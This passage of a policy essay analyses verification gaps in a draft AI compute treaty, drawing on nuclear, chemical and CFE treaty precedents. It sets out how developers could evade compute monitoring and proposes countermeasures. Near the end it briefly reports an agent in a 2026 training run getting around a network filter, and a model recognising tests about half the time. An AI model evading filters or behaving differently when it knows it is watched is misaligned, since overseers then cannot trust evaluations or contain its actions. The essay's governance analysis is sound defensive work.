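At that speed, 10²² FLOP takes 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP takes 731 days. They conclude that the owner of an exempt cluster could easily complete a training run large enough to require approval but would find a forbidden run "somewhat impractical".

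The calculation leaves out the limit of 10²³ FLOP for existing models, which the same cluster would reach in 73 days. This looks like the weakest point in the draft's limits. The owner could download a model already trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP and complete a forbidden modification in less than three months on hardware that no inspector visits.

Even two years may be less impractical than it sounds. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses a formula for the longest training run that makes sense. If chips, algorithms and budgets are improving fast, a developer who starts later with better equipment will overtake one who started early. The longest sensible run is therefore:

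T = 1 / (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

The three terms are the annual growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At recent rates, T is about four and a half months. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumed that under their treaty hardware would improve by 6 per cent a year, software by 50 per cent and spending by 3 per cent. This slower progress would raise T to 740 days, nine days more than an exempt cluster needs for 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would make a two-year run worth doing.

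The 731 days depend on favourable assumptions, and at 40 per cent utilisation the run would take two and a half years. But a lower limit on chips would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose 16 partly because lower limits would be increasingly infeasible, but they say the limit might have to fall to 8 anyway.

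Other drafters have set the limit much higher. A US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, and the rule proposed under it, covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. That limit is enough for a government that wants to know who is building the largest systems, but it would be useless for enforcing a training ban set at 10²⁴ FLOP, because 100,000 H100s can reach that total in a few hours.

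### Exempt quantities in nuclear and chemical treaties

Nuclear inspectors have worked with size exemptions for half a century. INFCIRC/153 is the IAEA's standard model for safeguards agreements, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of their nuclear material. Paragraph 37 lets a state ask the agency to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty tonnes of thorium, with separate allowances for depleted uranium. Paragraph 36 adds exemptions based on how material is used, such as for gram quantities of fissile material in measuring instruments.

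The kilogram is weighted by how useful the material would be for a bomb. Plutonium counts in full. For uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more, the IAEA multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so a kilogram at 50 per cent counts as half a kilogram. Below 20 per cent, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment, so a kilogram of ordinary reactor fuel at 4 per cent counts as eight grams. Measuring chips in H100-equivalents similarly allows one limit to apply to both fast and slow chips.

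The one-kilogram limit also applies to a country's total exempt material at any one time. The IAEA estimates that a first nuclear weapon takes about eight kilograms of plutonium, so a state that diverted its entire allowance would still be far short. Because the state has to request the exemption, the agency knows that the material exists. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a later agreement giving inspectors wider access, must also report how much material they have exempted under paragraph 37, where it is and what they use it for.

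Under paragraph 38, safeguards apply again if an operator wants to process or store exempt material together with safeguarded material. Without this rule, an operator short of safeguarded material could make up the difference from exempt stock before the inspectors arrived.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets several size limits for work with Schedule 1 chemicals, its most strictly controlled category, which includes sarin, VX and mustard gas. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams of them a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without any declaration or inspection. A facility that makes more, up to ten kilograms a year, needs its government's approval and is open to international inspectors. Each country may also have one "single small-scale facility" for larger amounts, where no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and all those above five litres may hold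 no more than 500 litres together. Inspectors can check the size of a vessel more easily than they can establish what was made in it. In total, a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes.

Like the chemical rules, the MIRI draft uses a sliding scale and limits equipment as well as output. But both older treaties cap each country's total, while the MIRI draft limits the size of each exempt cluster and lets a country have any number of them. This matters more for chips than for sarin, because chips in different cities can work on the same model without moving, whereas sarin stored in different cities has to be transported before it can be combined.

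### Splitting a run between exempt clusters

Suppose 100 exempt clusters, each with 16 H100s, train one model together. If splitting the work between clusters did not slow training, they would train a hundred times as fast as one cluster and reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 7.3 days. The chips would cost around $50 million at the 2025 price, which a large company or a state could easily afford but a hobbyist could not.

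*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares this with financial structuring, in which a money launderer splits a large payment into several, each too small for the bank to report. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements often confused in policy discussions: distributed training, in which a developer spreads the work over several clusters, and decentralised training, in which a community of volunteers contributes the hardware.

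Training across distant sites is less efficient than training at one site. Exchanging gradients over the internet after every step would take far too long, so each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites combine their changes. Chips may sit idle while they wait for the exchange. The copies also drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of the work.

The best measurement of idle time comes from Covenant-72B, a language model with about 72 billion parameters that was trained over the internet. Rahman reports that the run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP and that its chips spent 94.5 per cent of the time computing. If the hundred exempt clusters matched that percentage, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 7.7 days instead of 7.3. The treaty's limit is a number of operations, so the distance between clusters would delay the violation by about ten hours.

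The resulting model would be worse than one trained in a single place, though nobody has measured by how much at this scale. Rahman estimates with a simulator that two sites would achieve about 80 per cent of what the same chips would in one place, and 101 sites about 26 per cent. At 26 per cent, the hundred clusters would need four weeks to match the model that a single data centre could produce with 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure is rough because Rahman's simulated run with 101 sites was about twenty times larger, and the simulator's settings come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. But the estimate would have to be far too high for the exemption to work. Even at 5 per cent efficiency, the clusters would finish in five months.

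Rahman concludes that developers could use such methods to exceed every existing or proposed training limit with unregistered hardware. Rahman works at MIRI, the institute that published the draft being criticized.

The draft does address this with legal rules. It counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, however far apart they are, so the hundred sites would form a covered cluster of 1,600 chips, all of which would have to be in declared facilities. Article V forbids owners from combining exempt chips into a covered cluster, splitting up a covered cluster to avoid registration, or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Article VIII restricts research into methods of training outside monitored facilities.

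A run of 10²⁴ FLOP spread across a hundred sites would be illegal even without these rules, but the definition of a cluster is still useful because the violation begins as soon as the sites start working together. An inspector who shows that two sites with 16 chips each are training the same model doesn't have to establish how many operations they have done, which may be impossible after the fact. The rule on rotation is harder to apply because it depends on the owner's intention. A laboratory that moves its server to another building every few months may be avoiding inspectors, or it may be having problems with its leases.

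The definition can also cover people who mean no harm. For example, three hospitals with eight H100s each might train a diagnostic model together so that none has to hand over its patients' records. Kryś and colleagues list this kind of privacy among the benefits of decentralised training. The hospitals have 24 chips in total, so under the draft they would have to move their servers into declared facilities, even for a run far below 10²² FLOP. A volunteer project with members in thirty countries would also be covered, and the draft doesn't specify which government would have to register it.

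The draft's limit on memory makes split training less productive. Each site normally has to hold a copy of the model, so limiting its memory restricts the model's size. Developers can divide a model between sites, but that requires more communication and wastes more computation. Rahman estimates that a limit of 1,280 gigabytes would force a developer to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half. Rahman describes the MIRI draft as counting only speed and recommends adding a memory limit, which Article II now contains.

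A developer could also split a run over time. The draft applies its limits to each training run and doesn't specify whether successive runs on the same model are counted together. Ten runs of just under 10²² FLOP come to almost 10²³, and on a literal reading none of them would need approval. The limits should apply to the total compute used since the treaty took effect to train a model and any earlier model it was built from.

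*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more general objection from Mueller, who regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and thinks governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. His objection would succeed if inspectors had to detect every exchange of data between two sites. Rahman also expects that monitoring internet traffic would reveal very little. But split training still needs chips, and at 26 per cent efficiency it needs about four times as many as a single data centre. Kryś and colleagues also say that export controls remain relevant. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because many small sites can act as one.

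### How better algorithms shrink the exemption

Splitting lets developers do more computation on exempt chips. With algorithmic progress, the same computation produces a better model, so an exemption that was safe when governments agreed on it becomes steadily less safe even if everyone obeys the rules.

At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 16 chips today will take about five in a year and fewer than two in two years. The limit would have to fall just as fast to stop the abilities available to an exempt cluster from growing.

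Threefold is the low end of current estimates. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and Barnett, one of the four people who wrote the MIRI draft, doesn't settle on a figure. Progress should be slower under a treaty that restricted research, and Rahman's assumption of 50 per cent a year is one guess at how much slower. The table compares the three rates. Its last column gives the time until a run of 10²² FLOP, the largest that needs no approval, produces a model as capable as a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does at the start.

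| Annual fall in compute needed | Chip limit after one year | Chip limit after two years | Time until 10²² FLOP does the work of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Rahman's assumption under the treaty) | 11 | 7 | 11 years |
| 3-fold (low end of Barnett's range) | 5 | 2 | 4 years |
| 60-fold (high end of Barnett's range) | 0.3 | 0.004 | 13 months |

A limit on the number of chips becomes meaningless once it falls below one. The limit would fall that far in almost seven years at the slowest rate, two and a half years at threefold a year, and eight months at sixtyfold a year. After that, inspections would have to cover ordinary computers. Barnett thinks that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that trying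 would be morally undesirable.

The treaty doesn't have to keep abilities exactly constant if the original limit was cautious. If the limit starts ten times lower than it needs to be, that margin lasts about two years if progress is threefold a year, and less than seven months if it is sixtyfold. But the size of the margin is unknown, because according to Scher and colleagues, nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. To offset a jump like that, the treaty would have to cut a limit of 16 chips to about two, with hardly any warning.

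Enforcement would lag behind. The draft sets a 120-day deadline for the register, but the timetable in its appendix gives inspectors until the second year to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips. By then, progress at the threefold rate would require them to look for clusters of two. This is why Scher and colleagues regard restrictions on research as necessary. Someone who rejects those restrictions can still support a size exemption, but has to accept that it will last only a few years.

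### Ways to repair the exemption

A national cap on exempt chips is the obvious rule to borrow from the nuclear treaty. On the draft's assumptions, 32 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, so a cap that ruled out a forbidden run would have to be about 32 chips nationwide, or around 120 if the chips ran at 26 per cent efficiency. A country with a thousand university departments that each own eight H100s has 8,000 exempt chips, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half if they could all work together without loss. A cap low enough to rule out a forbidden run would therefore end ordinary research, whereas the nuclear cap is tolerable because hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry needs plutonium.

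A higher cap could still help alert other governments to a problem. If a country reports 8,000 exempt chips but its importers' records suggest it has 20,000, those governments have a reason to ask questions. But someone has to count the exempt chips, which the draft does not require.

Small clusters could be registered without being routinely inspected. An owner of even one H100 would give the authorities its serial number, its address and the name of whoever uses it, and would update the entry after a sale or a move. An unregistered chip would then again be evidence of a violation. Inspectors could use the register to visit a sample of sites and to look for patterns across sites, such as forty small clusters with the same owner. The three hospitals could keep their servers if the treaty let small joint projects register instead of moving.

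Scher and colleagues considered registering all such chips and sales but decided against it. They expected few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states had catalogued the covered clusters. But in the same document they estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Many of those are presumably in large clusters that the treaty would cover anyway. Still, if only a tenth of the lower figure were in sets of 16, more than 600 exempt clusters would never have appeared in any official record.

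Rahman recommends a chip registry combined with a way to verify each chip's location. He rates this combination highly effective against private developers and moderately effective against states, with a low burden on everyone else. Current chips can't verify their location in the way this requires, and most can't be upgraded to do so. A registry of existing chips would therefore depend on owners telling the truth, and a government that wanted to cheat could leave its own chips off.

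Sales records would help catch such omissions. The draft asks states to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, and a few manufacturers and server companies could supply most of the information about new chips. The records are weaker for second-hand chips and of little use for smuggled ones, since Barnett notes that smuggling may leave no formal trace. They work best as a check on the register, because an owner who wants to hide a purchase has to falsify the register entry and hope that the seller has falsified the sales record.

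Workers may be a better source than either, because a hundred sites need far more people to install and repair the machines than one data centre does, and any of them could report the project. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private developers, but not against states. Lowering the limit from 16 chips to 8 would double the number of sites the project needs and so increase its risk of exposure. It would also bring many more harmless owners under inspection, and Barnett warns that lower limits make tracking harder and more intrusive.

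None of this stops progress from eroding the limit, so the treaty needs a way to change it. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, but by the first one, threefold annual progress would have made the original limit 27 times too high. The Director-General can make urgent changes, but they lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves them, so either the United States or China could restore the old limit by withholding approval.

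Under an automatic review, the limit would instead fall each year at a rate the technical body had measured, unless both governments agreed to keep it unchanged. Article XIII already lets the body test models from approved training runs to see whether the limits need revising, and those tests would provide some of the data. But approved runs may use only techniques on the body's list, so the tests would tend to miss improvements a secret developer had made. The body would have to add a margin for these, and governments would argue about its size.

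Every reduction in the limit would also make some legal clusters illegal. If the limit fell from 16 to 11, a laboratory with 12 chips would have to declare them or give one up. If the authorities had a register, they could write to that laboratory and allow it a few months to comply. Otherwise, they would have to search again for small clusters each year, among owners who may not know that the rule has changed.

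## Exempting activities by purpose and limiting access to sensitive sites

Inspectors can verify an exemption based on size by measuring the hardware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists operations per second, memory and the connections between machines among the properties of compute they could examine. An exemption based on purpose is harder to verify because no instrument measures why someone is running the chips. An H100 that processes a hospital's scans in the morning can train a forbidden model in the afternoon without any rewiring.

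An owner can change what chips are used for with one command, whereas exceeding a limit on the number of chips requires buying more, which takes time and leaves invoices. Honest people can also disagree about a purpose. A team that teaches a model to find mistakes in its own code may regard this as safety research, while a rival would say the team is making the model a better programmer. Inspectors therefore have to look for traces that the permitted work would leave and the forbidden work wouldn't. Some exemptions offer many such traces and others hardly any.

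### The carve-outs in Article IV

Article IV(4) of the MIRI draft lets the technical body authorise "carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and anything else the Director-General considers safe. An exempt training run may exceed the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP if the body oversees it. An exempt run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may receive a presumption of approval. The United States and China can each veto a carveout.

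There is demand for such a rule. EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins, reported in 2024 that it used 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train the largest version of its ESM3 model, just over the draft's limit. Drug researchers would not accept a treaty that banned the next such model because of the dangers of chatbots.

The paragraph sets no maximum size for an exempt run. It also doesn't specify what evidence of purpose the developer must provide, or what happens to the model afterwards. The category of "other activities deemed safe" is limited only by the Director-General's judgement and the two vetoes. The vetoes may work well while the two governments distrust each other, but less well if they start trading approvals.

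Other parts of Article IV limit the damage. The carve-out paragraph does not waive the technical body's list of approved techniques or the duty to show inspectors the training code and data. Inspectors would therefore scrutinize an exempt training run more closely than most ordinary inference, and they could judge its purpose far better from the code and data than from a power meter alone.

### Inference for customers

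An operator who claims that its chips only run inference can offer the evidence described earlier, such as recomputed samples, current readings and cryptographic proofs, which take extra computation. It can also show that it has real customers, who pay bills, send requests at all hours from many places, and complain when the service fails.

A company could abuse the exemption even if its declarations are accurate. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) points out that a model sold to outside customers could do AI research whose results then return to the company. The chips would still be running inference for a paying customer, as declared. To rule this out, inspectors would need to know who the customers are and what they request, but many customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no transcripts. An automated classifier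 could label these customers' requests as they arrive and store only the labels, but someone would have to check the classifier.

How much this matters depends on how much research a model can do. Scher and colleagues were willing to exempt most inference because, as of August 2025, existing models didn't obviously seem capable enough to speed up work on creating superintelligence. They warned that monitoring would become harder the longer models' abilities kept growing.

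That assumption has quickly become outdated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports this estimate along with the objection that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown even faster. The essay also quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, which says the company may soon meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If models now do a noticeable share of AI research, a treaty's exemption for inference also covers some of the activity the treaty was written to stop.

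Several recent proposals would push compute towards inference. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that governments could enforce a temporary pause by making companies spend all their compute on inference. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes waiting until automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, then giving companies incentives to shift resources into inference and new applications, or into safer research. These schemes are attractive because the public would keep the benefits of existing models, but they would also give companies a strong incentive to label other computing jobs as inference.

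### Inference that feeds reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the hardest case for an inference exemption, because most of its computation is inference, in which a model attempts tasks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that a developer could generate those attempts on the 95 per cent of its chips that inspectors monitor and calculate the changes to the model on a hidden 5 per cent, with little loss of efficiency. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, distinguishes inference that serves users from inference used in training, and suggests that the second might be a form of recursive self-improvement.

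The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues counts the attempts as part of the training run, so the 95 per cent would not be legally exempt. But inspectors still have to discover that the attempts are feeding a hidden run. The ordinary test, whether a chip is doing inference, would not reveal this because the chips generating the attempts are doing inference.

The essay proposes three countermeasures and estimates that any one of them would probably make such training impractical with current algorithms:

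- Inspectors could show that the declared model's replies account for more than 95 per cent of the computation or memory in use. A cheat would then gain little from the monitored chips that the hidden ones couldn't already provide.
- They could have the chips' memory erased every few minutes, which would remove any undeclared model.
- They could recompute replies precisely enough that less than 0.01 per cent of the outgoing traffic could carry anything else. Current prototypes reach about 1 per cent.

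Nobody had demonstrated any of these at the required accuracy when the essay first appeared. The author later added that developing them at short notice now seemed feasible, and expected prototypes of some within months. Their estimated effect is modest. They would cause at least a year of delay, but the author makes no firm prediction for a case where AI systems are themselves inventing new training methods.

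Another reply is to look for the hidden 5 per cent. A developer with 100,000 H100s would need about 5,000 more in secret, fewer than the 10,000 that Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find. According to the essay, which is more pessimistic, intelligence agencies' counts of hidden weapons have historically had a median error of about 15 per cent. If estimates of chips were no better, a hidden 5 per cent would fall within that error.

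Rules could instead limit what training achieves, regardless of what each chip is for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan also explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, because that comes afterwards. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, which is the method hardest to catch under an inference exemption.

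### Safety research

Safety research has a strong claim to an exemption, because a slowdown is supposed to give researchers time to make AI safer. But it is also the activity whose effects can most easily differ from its purpose. Someone studying why a model misbehaves may learn how to make it more useful. In safety evaluations, researchers sometimes train a model to stop refusing requests so they can find out what it can do, which deliberately makes it more dangerous during the test.

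Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define the term for a scheme that would restrict the compute companies spend on making models more capable. They want a definition that reasonable experts would apply in the same way, and that would still slow progress if companies redescribed their work to avoid the restrictions. They accept that it will misclassify some projects and prefer it to err by treating harmless work as capabilities work. Their simplest option is to count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. They suggest dropping the exemption for narrow safety research if it proves too hard to adjudicate.

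Without the safety exemption, every safety experiment would use up part of the company's compute allowance. Westover and Sheffield defend the exemption partly because it lets companies put their remaining compute into safety. Exempting small activities may remove some of the conflict. Westover and Sheffield consider activities that need little computation negligible for their purposes, and the MIRI draft already exempts training runs below 10²² FLOP. Only large safety projects would then need an exemption by purpose, and there should be few enough of them for reviewers to read each proposal.

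For those projects, a research plan written before the work starts is better evidence than a description written afterwards. Inspectors could also ask what happened to the resulting model. If the purpose was to test a model with its refusals removed, the developer has no need to keep it after the test and should be able to delete it in front of a witness. A company that wants to use the model in its next product was not building it only for a test.

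### Medical and driving systems

Specialised systems leave clearer evidence of their purpose. A company training a driving system needs recordings from cameras and other sensors, and the finished model has to fit on a computer inside a car, so inspectors can check the data and the model's size. A training run that uses billions of pages of text and produces a model too large for any vehicle is probably not for driving, although developers sometimes train a large model first and then use it to train a smaller one.

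A protein model is similarly easy to recognise from its data. A medical chatbot is much harder to recognise, because developers usually make one by further training a general model, so it would also be able to write code and discuss history. Inspectors could test the model before and after the training run on tasks unrelated to medicine. If its programming improved as much as its diagnoses, the exemption covered more than medicine.

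The exemption should depend on the data, the starting model and the measured result. A contract with a hospital is weak evidence that a project should be exempt, because the hospital may sincerely want a diagnostic tool while the developer wants the experience of training it. A medical purpose doesn't guarantee safety either, since a model that designs proteins for drugs might help someone design a toxin.

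### Idle and spare chips

Operators keep some chips idle for good reasons. Machines fail, and a data centre needs replacements that can take over at once. New racks also sit idle for weeks while engineers connect them.

The easiest claim to test is that a chip is idle, which an inspector can check with a current monitor such as Kimpson's. The monitoring has to be continuous, because an inspector who finds a chip idle one day can't tell whether it was running the night before. At a site with 10,000 H100s, chips that are idle 7 per cent of the time over 30 days could perform about 7 × 10²³ FLOP in that idle time, which is most of the compute needed for a forbidden training run.

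A sensible rule would treat two kinds of spare hardware separately. Operators could unplug chips they don't expect to need soon, and inspectors could seal them. Machines that must stay powered and ready would remain metered, and the treaty could limit their number. The MIRI draft doesn't exempt either kind. It treats surplus chips the same way as broken ones, so an operator can't declare fewer chips by calling some of them spare.

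### A disclosure scheme based on purpose

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for sorting all of a company's compute by purpose. AI companies would log every job on their chips and publish a breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, for an independent auditor to verify. Each log entry would include the chip-hours used and details specific to the kind of work, such as the code and data for a research job, or the customer's access key and the amount of text for inference.

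The company would then use both AI and human reviewers to classify each job. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as any compute that helps make models more capable, including work that also improves safety. Their definition covers experiments with algorithms, data preparation, training, and inference that supports any of these. In a shorter post of the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) show how an example company's disclosure might change after it moved compute away from capabilities research.

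| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer inference that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer inference that feeds back into training counts towards capabilities, which brings the total to 66 per cent before the change and 20 per cent after it. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

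Dean and Larsen identify seven attacks on the scheme, including misclassification, which worries them because it can happen without deliberate lying. If a company has to keep capabilities work below 15 per cent, its managers will tend to view any project with a safety aspect as safety work, and several hundred such decisions could move a lot of compute into that category. Use of another firm's chips worries them because it too can happen without deliberate lying.

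Under the proposal, companies would describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects in each disclosure, chosen at random and weighted by compute use. By the sampling formula given earlier, if 10 per cent of non-capabilities compute was mislabelled, the sample would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If only 1 per cent was mislabelled, the chance would fall to 26 per cent. A reader would still have to recognise the mislabelling from the project's description, which the people who mislabelled it may have written.

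Dean and Larsen say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried hard to cheat. They reached this figure by reasoning about a proposal rather than by measuring the error of an audit. If it means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for capabilities might actually be using 21 per cent. That would weaken the slowdown without defeating it, because the example company started at 66 per cent.

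The same error would ruin a treaty like the MIRI draft, because among 100,000 H100s it could hide six forbidden training runs a month. Purpose-based accounts can therefore support an agreement to slow down much sooner than they can support a ban. Lifland adds that auditors must also check for compute outside the accounts.

### The 2026 pauses

Companies drew similar boundaries for themselves in 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to its September account, *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described halting outside cyber evaluations and pausing "higher-risk" reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI stopped training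 and testing its most capable models, and stopped inference in which they used tools, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter.

These pauses were expensive, and nothing suggests that they were a sham, but each company decided what its pause covered, carried it out and judged when it could end. OpenAI's first announcement didn't cover reinforcement learning that wasn't "deployment-focused", apart from the one large run. Anthropic's didn't cover training in environments that the company considered lower-risk, and OpenAI's September pause didn't cover less capable models. No inspection agreement gave an outsider the right to check the chips.

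An inspector could test some claims about a cluster's activity more easily than others. Current readings can contradict a company's claim that a cluster has stopped all training, but they can't test a claim that it has stopped only deployment-focused training, because that differs from other training in what the company intends to do with the model.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that outside testers found that Astra, the OpenAI model at issue in August, could tell around half the time that it was being tested. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it. The podcast attributes such decisions to competition, since every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers. Anyone inside a company who had to decide whether the next project was exempt would face the same pressure.

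### Military and intelligence computing

Armies and intelligence agencies will want the strongest exemption but offer the least evidence for it, because no government will show a rival the code it uses to find submarines. Article VII(5) of the MIRI draft addresses this by letting the technical body vary its methods according to how likely a cluster is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. At more sensitive facilities, foreign inspectors might have less physical access and face stricter security rules, and the body might rely more on automated checks.

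These two considerations conflict at the sites that matter most. A military cluster built for AI is both very likely to be used for AI and very sensitive. The paragraph also replaces today's most effective method with the least effective ones. Scher and colleagues themselves say that remote monitoring probably has security flaws that an owner could exploit. Because operators must switch off chips that the body can't verify, the paragraph might force a defence ministry to choose between admitting foreign inspectors and shutting down its data centre.

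Inspectors can gather some evidence without entering a building. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, inspectors stood at the gates of former missile factories and could weigh or scan vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but they couldn't go inside. Similarly, inspectors at the gate of a military data centre could count the chips going in and out, and the owner could provide meter readings for the whole site.

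Differences in arithmetic may help separate AI training from work that isn't AI. Physicists simulating nuclear explosions usually need 64-bit numbers, while AI training uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones, so the technical body could use its power over numerical precision to keep the two apart. An H100 restricted to 64-bit arithmetic reaches at most about 67 trillion operations a second, roughly a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed. If the restriction held, the owner could keep its secrets but would have a poor machine for training.

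If none of this is enough, the remaining safeguard is to limit the number of chips under reduced access. Five thousand H100s could complete a forbidden run in about six days at 40 per cent utilisation. A quota small enough to be harmless would be too small for a modern army, so a government that insists on a larger one is asking others to trust that it won't use the chips for a forbidden run.

### Submarine fuel under paragraph 14

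Nuclear safeguards have included an exemption by purpose since 1972. Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, lets a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives. The drafters had naval reactors in mind, because several states without nuclear weapons were then interested in nuclear-powered ships.

The state must tell the agency about the activity and make clear that the material isn't subject to a promise of peaceful use and won't be used for nuclear weapons while safeguards are suspended. The two sides must then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances of the suspension. The state must keep the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and safeguards resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful work. The agency's agreement covers only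 timing, procedures and reporting, and the agency doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified knowledge of it.

No state had put the provision into practice when Australia and Brazil asked to discuss it. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with help from the United States and Britain under AUKUS. It would receive the reactors as complete, welded units, and has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or make reactor fuel. Each submarine would carry several hundred kilograms of weapons-grade fuel by outside estimates, enough for more than a dozen bombs at the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb.

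Brazil is building its own submarine and would make the fuel itself from uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent. Its separate agreement with Argentina, their joint inspection agency and the IAEA provides for "special procedures" while material is used for propulsion. The difficult question for Brazil is when that use begins. If it began only when fuel entered the reactor, inspectors could follow the uranium through enrichment and fabrication. If it began earlier, military secrecy would cover part of a civilian industry. Unlike Australia, Brazil has not accepted the Additional Protocol.

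The IAEA was still negotiating both arrangements in 2025. Its Director General, Rafael Grossi, has said he will bring each to the agency's Board of Governors. China disputes that paragraph 14 was meant to cover a transfer of weapons-grade uranium from nuclear-armed states, and wants all member states to take part in the decision. Australia and its partners regard the arrangement as a matter for Australia and the agency. The exemption existed for half a century before any state tried to use it, and these first attempts have led to years of argument about its scope.

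Paragraph 14 would give an AI treaty some useful rules. A government could exempt military chips from monitoring only after declaring their number and type, and monitoring would resume when the chips returned to civilian work. But chips can be misused much faster than reactor fuel. To divert fuel from a sealed submarine reactor, a state has to bring the vessel into port, cut into it, and process the fuel chemically. An officer could switch a military cluster to forbidden training in minutes and back again before the next report. The nuclear exemption is tolerable partly because the reactor itself slows cheating, and military chips would need some physical restriction with the same effect.

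### Soviet tanks in the coastal defence forces

NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) in November 1990 to limit tanks, artillery, armoured combat vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Article III exempted some equipment because of its status, including equipment in production, in museums, used for research, awaiting export or disposal, or in transit. It also exempted certain armoured vehicles and helicopters because internal security organisations held them.

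The dispute arose over a holder that wasn't on the list. The Soviet Union had reassigned three army divisions in Europe to the navy as coastal defence forces, and claimed that their equipment didn't count because the talks had excluded naval forces. Including the naval infantry, the units had 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Being under naval command didn't make this equipment less useful on land. The Soviet Union also left out armoured vehicles that guarded its strategic missiles. The other signatories answered that the treaty counted all listed equipment in the area, whichever service owned it, unless Article III excluded it.

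The Soviet Union had also moved some 57,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces east of the Urals before signature. This broke no rule, since the treaty did not yet bind anyone and didn't cover Asia. But it left the Soviet Union with far less equipment to destroy than the negotiators had expected, and the surplus still existed within reach by rail.

The United States held back ratification until the parties settled both matters in June 1991. The Soviet Union accepted a binding obligation to offset the equipment of the coastal and naval infantry units with equal reductions elsewhere in the area, so it could keep the units but gained no extra tanks by classifying them as coastal or naval. It also made a political pledge to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals by the end of 1995, about a quarter of what it had moved there.

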